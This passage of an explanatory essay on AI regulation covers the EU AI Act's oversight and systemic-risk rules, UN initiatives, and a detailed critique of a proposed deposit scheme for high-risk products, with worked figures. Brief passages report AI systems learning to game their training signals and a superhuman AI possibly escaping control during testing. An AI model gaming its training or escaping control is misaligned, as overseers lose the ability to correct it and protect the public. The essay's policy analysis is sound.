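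They also criticised the lack of liability rules and considered the fines uncertain, since the draft set only maximum amounts of 10 to 30 million euros. These figures understate the possible penalties, because the draft also allowed large companies to be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. A company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could have faced a fine of 6 billion.

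The adopted Act, in force since August 2024, still has no general permit procedure and no liability rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised product liability directive partly fills the gap by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Injured people will not have to prove that a company was at fault, but they will generally still have to show that a defect caused their injury.

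#### Does the Act prohibit superhuman AI?

Schmidt and Voeneky suggested that Article 14 of the draft, on human oversight, could be read as prohibiting the aim of building superhuman AI. The article requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. If nobody could effectively oversee a superhuman AI, no company could meet this requirement.

The adopted text makes this reading hard to defend. Article 14 still requires effective oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of their purpose, such as recruitment or law enforcement. Superhuman intelligence alone does not put a system in that class. The Act also excludes research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it can hardly prohibit the aim of building a superhuman one. Under the draft, overseers were to "fully understand"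 a system's capacities and limitations, but under the adopted text they are to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

The rules still bar companies from selling a system for a high-risk use in the EU if people cannot effectively oversee it, however intelligent it is. This narrower prohibition could matter, but it would not prevent a disaster during development. Its start date has also been in question, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many high-risk obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

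#### Rules on systemic risk

The Act deals with catastrophic risk more directly in its rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is capable enough to create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies must test such models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks listed in the Act's introductory recitals include help with chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems in keeping AI under control. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 includes loss of control among the risks that companies should assess.

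These rules come much closer to Voeneky's concern with superhuman AI than anything in the draft. They still don't require a permit, though a company must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers may be enough when a model causes harm gradually, but they are a poor safeguard if it causes an irreversible disaster soon after release.

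The Act also partly adopts the separation of experts that Voeneky wanted. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers, can warn the Commission about systemic risks. Companies and civil society sit together in a separate advisory forum.

Schmidt and Voeneky welcomed the Commission's power to change the list of high-risk uses as technology developed, but *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* describes annual reviews of the prohibited and high-risk uses as far too slow. It wrongly states that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, because Article 7 allows both. Its complaint about speed is stronger, since a new model can appear and spread well within a year.

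| Instrument | Is it binding? | States' duties to protect rights | Catastrophic risk | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | No | Little | Only indirectly, through the ability to shut systems down | Mixed expert group, including companies |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | No | Yes, as recommendations | No specific rules | Encourages broad involvement |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Yes | No specific rules | Public consultation where appropriate |
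| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Mainly through duties on companies | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Independent panel and advisory forum |

### A global framework?

The subtitle of Voeneky's 2025 chapter refers to a need for international AI regulation, and the UN has taken some steps toward it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel resembles the independent group Voeneky proposes, but it may only assess evidence, not prescribe policy. The General Assembly also set up a regular dialogue on AI governance for governments and other participants. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

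On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework could fill the gap in the UNESCO Recommendation, especially if it covered superhuman AI and stated what governments must do about it. But the deadline makes a binding treaty unlikely. The OECD needed about a year to produce non-binding principles, and the Council of Europe took more than five years after the Helsinki conference to produce a treaty that states could sign.

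## What does the Cambridge Handbook add, and how would its deposit scheme work?

Human rights law is slow, so Voeneky needed a faster process to go with it. She and Schmidt proposed one in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. She edited the book with the neurologist Philipp Kellmeyer, the philosopher Oliver Mueller and the roboticist Wolfram Burgard. Cambridge University Press published it in October 2022, and it is free to read online.

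### The Handbook

Many of the 28 chapters are linked to an online conference that the editors held in June 2020. The book's eight parts cover foundations, governance, liability, fairness, data, corporate governance, healthcare and neurotechnology, and security and armed conflict.

A few chapters bear on catastrophic risk or legitimacy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo warn that AI systems often learn to game the signals used to train them, and suggest training some systems to help supervise more advanced ones. The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose attitude to risk an AI system should adopt, since one user may reasonably be cautious while a regulator responsible for thousands of similar decisions has reason to go by the average result. The political philosopher Mathias Risse opens the part on *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* by arguing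 that AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the right efforts.

The handbook's authors do not all start from Voeneky's human rights approach. Kellmeyer comes close to it, arguing that existing human rights are a sufficient legal basis for protecting mental privacy, though they still have to become enforceable in practice. Ralf Poscher, a legal scholar, argues against treating data protection as a separate right. In the *Introduction*, where Voeneky, Kellmeyer and their co-editors state what they agree on, they mention scientific progress, stability and human flourishing, but not human rights.

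In a review for the journal *Prometheus*, Franklin finds that the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* discusses liability more than any other kind of responsibility. Franklin gives the deposit scheme as one of the main examples of this emphasis.

### Why not rely on permits and lawsuits?

A state can require a permit before a company sells a dangerous product, or it can let injured people sue afterwards. In *Fostering the Common Good*, Schmidt and Voeneky (2022) argue that both methods have failed and that combining them is not enough.

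Their examples of failed prevention are the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had certified before two crashes killed 346 people, and the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to cheat on emissions tests. Their main example of failed liability is the American opioid crisis. Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy while facing thousands of claims. In 2021 a judge conditionally approved a settlement that would have protected Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, from future opioid lawsuits. The US Supreme Court rejected that protection in 2024, after years of litigation.

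The examples show that both methods can fail, but some support a deposit better than others. Boeing and Volkswagen survived and paid billions, so the prospect of escaping liability through bankruptcy probably doesn't explain their conduct. Purdue fits the argument better, but OxyContin was a licensed medicine, so the opioid crisis is a failure of prevention as well as liability.

### The seven elements

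Schmidt and Voeneky call their scheme "adaptive regulation". It would work like this:

1. A commission of independent experts evaluates any product that falls into a category the law treats as high-risk. If the product is new and has no track record, the experts propose test cases.
2. If they confirm that it is high-risk, the experts write scenarios of what could go wrong, with a possible loss and a probability for each.
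3. They set the deposit, or "regulatory capital", according to the risk and the company's financial situation.
4. The company pays the deposit into a fund before it starts selling. The fund pays for any damage the product causes, and returns the money after perhaps 5 to 10 years if there has been none.
5. The company monitors the product in use and collects data on its effects.
6. The company develops a way of testing the product's safety, and the experts set the benchmark it has to meet. Without such a test, the product cannot go on sale.
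7. The experts re-evaluate the product regularly, possibly every year, and can raise or lower the deposit.

A company with a new self-driving taxi might start with a large deposit, because nobody knows how the car will perform on unusual roads. If three years of data showed few accidents, the experts could return part of the money early.

The monitoring and testing depend heavily on the company's honesty. Volkswagen knew what the emissions tests measured and designed its cars to pass them. An AI company that helps design its own safety test could do something similar, so the commission would need the power to run its own tests and inspect the raw data.

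Parliament would give the commission its legitimacy by passing a law on how it appoints members and reaches decisions. States could also accept different levels of risk. Schmidt and Voeneky imagine a country with an ageing population and poor public transport that wants self-driving cars early and might make its permit easier to get, provided companies pay the deposit. This is reasonable for cars, because most of the people at risk live in the country that made the choice. It is much harder to justify for an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic, because a country that tolerated the risk would be accepting it on behalf of its neighbours.

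### Why a company may prefer the riskier product

The case for a deposit rests on a simple model of a company that can go bankrupt. The company starts with 100 (in millions of euros, say) and wants to maximise its expected wealth. It can develop either of two products, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With the safer product, the company ends up with 110 if all goes well and minus 50 after a disaster. With the riskier one, it ends up with 112 or minus 9,900.

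A negative figure means the company owes more than it has. It goes bankrupt, its owners are left with nothing, and other people bear the rest of the loss.

| | Safer product | Riskier product |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth if all goes well (99%) | 110 | 112 |
| Wealth after a disaster (1%), if the company had to pay in full | −50 | −9,900 |
| Expected wealth when bankruptcy caps the loss at zero | 108.9 | 110.88 |
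| Expected loss that others bear | 0.5 | 99 |
| Expected wealth after a charge equal to that loss | 108.4 | 11.88 |

Without regulation, the company chooses the riskier product because 110.88 is more than 108.9. It would do so even if the disaster cost a thousand times as much. A charge equal to the expected uncovered loss makes the company choose the safer product.

Schmidt and Voeneky conclude that neither the size of the loss nor its probability affects the company's decision. Probability is irrelevant only because both products can bankrupt the company and are equally likely to do so. If the safer product always left the company with 110, it would be the better choice once the riskier product's chance of disaster rose above about 1.8 per cent. Companies therefore have some reason to avoid bankruptcy, but no reason to care how much damage they would leave unpaid.

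#### The formula

The chapter takes its formula from work on banking by the economist Viral Acharya and colleagues:

deposit = (g ÷ c) × P × ES

P is the probability that the company goes bankrupt, and ES, the "expected shortfall", is the average uncovered loss if it does. Each unit of uncovered loss costs society g, and a unit of money is worth c to the company at the start. If g and c are equal, the riskier product requires a deposit of 1 × 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 and the safer one 1 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If each euro of uncovered loss costs society two euros, perhaps because victims lose their homes or go without treatment, the deposits double.

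The chapter's definition of expected shortfall already includes the probability of bankruptcy, so the formula, read literally, counts that probability twice. The deposits would then be 0.99 and 0.005, and the company would go back to the riskier product. The definition looks like a mistake, because a footnote in the chapter describes expected shortfall as the average loss if the unwanted event occurs.

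#### A deposit is not a charge

A more serious mismatch is that the formula treats the deposit as money the company never gets back, whereas the scheme returns it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose investors supply the deposit of 99. They have a 99 per cent chance of recovering it, so their expected loss is only 0.99. The riskier product is then worth 109.89, still more than the safer one at about 108.9.

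The remaining cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 3 per cent a year, locking up 99 for five years costs about 15.8, which is enough to make the safer product the better choice. The incentive would therefore depend largely on whether the fund pays interest, which Schmidt and Voeneky do not specify.

The deposit would also cover very little of the damage. In the example, the fund holds 99 against an uncovered loss of 9,900, or 1 per cent, although they write that the deposit ensures compensation for all damage. A refundable deposit of 9,900 would solve both problems, because it would pay for the whole disaster and the company's expected loss would be 99. But a company that starts with 100 is unlikely to find investors to fund such a deposit.

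A common fund could pay out more than separate accounts. If 100 companies with similar but independent risks each paid in 99, the fund would hold 9,900, enough for one disaster. Schmidt and Voeneky prefer separate accounts because they don't want the makers of safe products to pay for other companies' disasters. If damage exceeds a company's deposit, the company must pay the rest, but in the cases that worry them most it will be bankrupt. They mention a common fund as an alternative, with the state guaranteeing refunds to the companies that caused no harm, so taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

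### When the experts disagree

In the example, an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would ask for a deposit of 99, while one who puts it at 0.1 per cent would ask for 9.9. Schmidt and Voeneky would give more weight to the expert with the better record, using a method that actuaries call credibility theory.

The method uses the variance of each expert's past estimates, a measure of how widely those estimates scatter. The first expert's weight is the second expert's variance divided by the sum of both variances. With variances of 1 and 4, the first expert's weight is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and the second's is 0.2. The combined deposit is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 9.9, or about 81.

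This method is harder to manipulate than taking the highest or lowest estimate, but low variance doesn't guarantee accuracy. An expert who always underestimates losses by the same amount would get a high weight. The commission would have to correct for that by comparing estimates with what happened. It could do this for car accidents within a few years, but not for AI disasters that kill millions of people, because nobody has a track record of predicting them.

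### Objections and replies

Start-ups may not be able to afford a deposit. Schmidt and Voeneky reply that investors often support young companies through years of losses, and would know that they could get this money back. The requirement might also make investors look harder at risks that the founders play down. If investors still refuse and the product would serve the public, the state could help. In the German version, they cite nuclear power as a precedent. German law in principle makes operators liable without limit, but the state takes over above 2.5 billion euros. The danger of such state support, as with nuclear power, is that a company has less reason to be careful when it risks public money.

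Schmidt and Voeneky respond to the worry about over-regulation by saying that lawmakers would define the high-risk categories after consulting companies, developers and researchers, and should include only the most evident cases. They answer critics who would say it is too early to regulate by arguing that legislation takes so long that waiting for certainty may mean acting too late, whereas experts can adjust a deposit as they learn more. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) makes much the same case for rules that come early enough to prevent harm but are flexible enough to allow innovation.

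They see no reason why independent experts should be harder to find for AI than for medicine, where expert commissions already review drug trials. Disclosure rules could exclude people with close ties to a company, and a mixed membership would reduce bias. This seems too optimistic, given Voeneky's own doubts about the independence of the OECD's experts. The few people who understand the most advanced systems are especially likely to have close ties to AI companies.

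Schmidt and Voeneky object to compulsory insurance, the obvious alternative to a deposit. They argue that insurers lack data on new products, cannot easily spread the risk of rare disasters and charge for their services. They also point to past failures. Germany's genetic engineering law provided for compulsory insurance, but by 2021 the government had still not issued the regulation needed to put it into effect.

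These are good reasons not to rely on insurance alone. But the expert commission would have no more data than the insurers, and its members would not lose their own money if they set the deposit too low. For ordinary accidents, where insurers can pool many similar risks, insurance would probably compensate victims better than separate deposits.

### Would it work for existential risk?

A fund, like Nozick's compensation, is no use after human extinction, so the deposit could only help by discouraging companies from taking the risk. Suppose a regulator values each life at 1 million dollars, far less than American agencies generally use. Losing 8 billion people would cost 8,000 trillion dollars. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 the formula gives a deposit of 800 billion dollars, and at a risk of 1 in 10 it gives 800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. A deposit that large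 would amount to a ban, and an outright ban would be simpler and would not require anyone to put a price on human life.

The deposit also comes too late, because it falls due when a product enters the market, and Schmidt and Voeneky explicitly exempt research and development. A superhuman AI might escape control while its developers were still testing it, and a company that used such a system only internally might never have to pay. Lawmakers could require the deposit at the start of large training runs, using a computing threshold like the one in the EU AI Act, but the experts would then have to assess a system that did not yet exist.

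The formula also needs the probability of disaster. For cases where nobody knows it, Schmidt and Voeneky refer to mathematical methods that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the experts in the earlier example could say only that the chance of disaster was between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the deposit could be anything from about 1 to 990. The German version leaves the exact valuation under such uncertainty outside its scope.

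This is especially awkward for Voeneky, because she put utilitarianism second for lack of the figures the deposit scheme needs, and the scheme's formula aims to maximise overall wealth. The scheme can still fit her wider argument if human rights law first rules out the risks a company may not take, however large the deposit. The chapter doesn't say where that limit lies. It promises to discuss a framework for superhuman AI, but mostly argues that one is needed, because the possible profits are so large that companies will try to build such a system anyway.

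The scheme is much better suited to products that could cause serious but limited damage, such as medical devices, vehicles and trading systems. Their makers can raise meaningful deposits, and experts can learn from accidents.

### Newer proposals

In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) examines how well eight recent EU digital laws can adapt. His criteria are whether each law provides for observing its effects, deciding when a change is needed, making the change and learning from it. The deposit scheme does fairly well on these criteria because it includes monitoring, yearly reviews and adjustable deposits.

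But Schrepel distinguishes updating the details of a sound framework from replacing a framework whose assumptions have failed. His example is the late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act. The draft classified AI systems by purpose, which did not work for these models, and lawmakers could fix this only because they had not yet adopted the Act. The deposit scheme has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the danger begins when a product goes on sale, and the commission could not change that assumption by adjusting deposits. Schrepel also warns that rules which change too freely threaten legal certainty. A company that plans for a deposit of 10 million euros could reasonably complain if the experts asked for 500 million a year later without publishing their reasons.

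*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" as part of a system for continually re-estimating AI risk. Regulators would limit how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. Like the deposit, these limits require estimates of probability and harm, but they seem the better tool for catastrophic risks because a company could not exceed them by paying more.

Other proposals would use lawsuits before a catastrophe happens. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages against companies when their AI systems cause limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a disaster too large to compensate. This avoids having to set a deposit in advance, but it works only if such near misses occur and somebody sues over them.

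In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the makers of AI systems under federal product liability law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that members of Congress had since put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them yet law. All three would go further than the AI LEAD Act by letting the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the permit that Schmidt and Voeneky found missing from the EU's draft.

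The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The evaluators could notice a danger during development, before any deposit was due. But the liability rule would have the weakness that Schmidt and Voeneky identified, because a developer that went bankrupt could leave most of its victims unpaid. A deposit or compulsory insurance could cover part of that loss.
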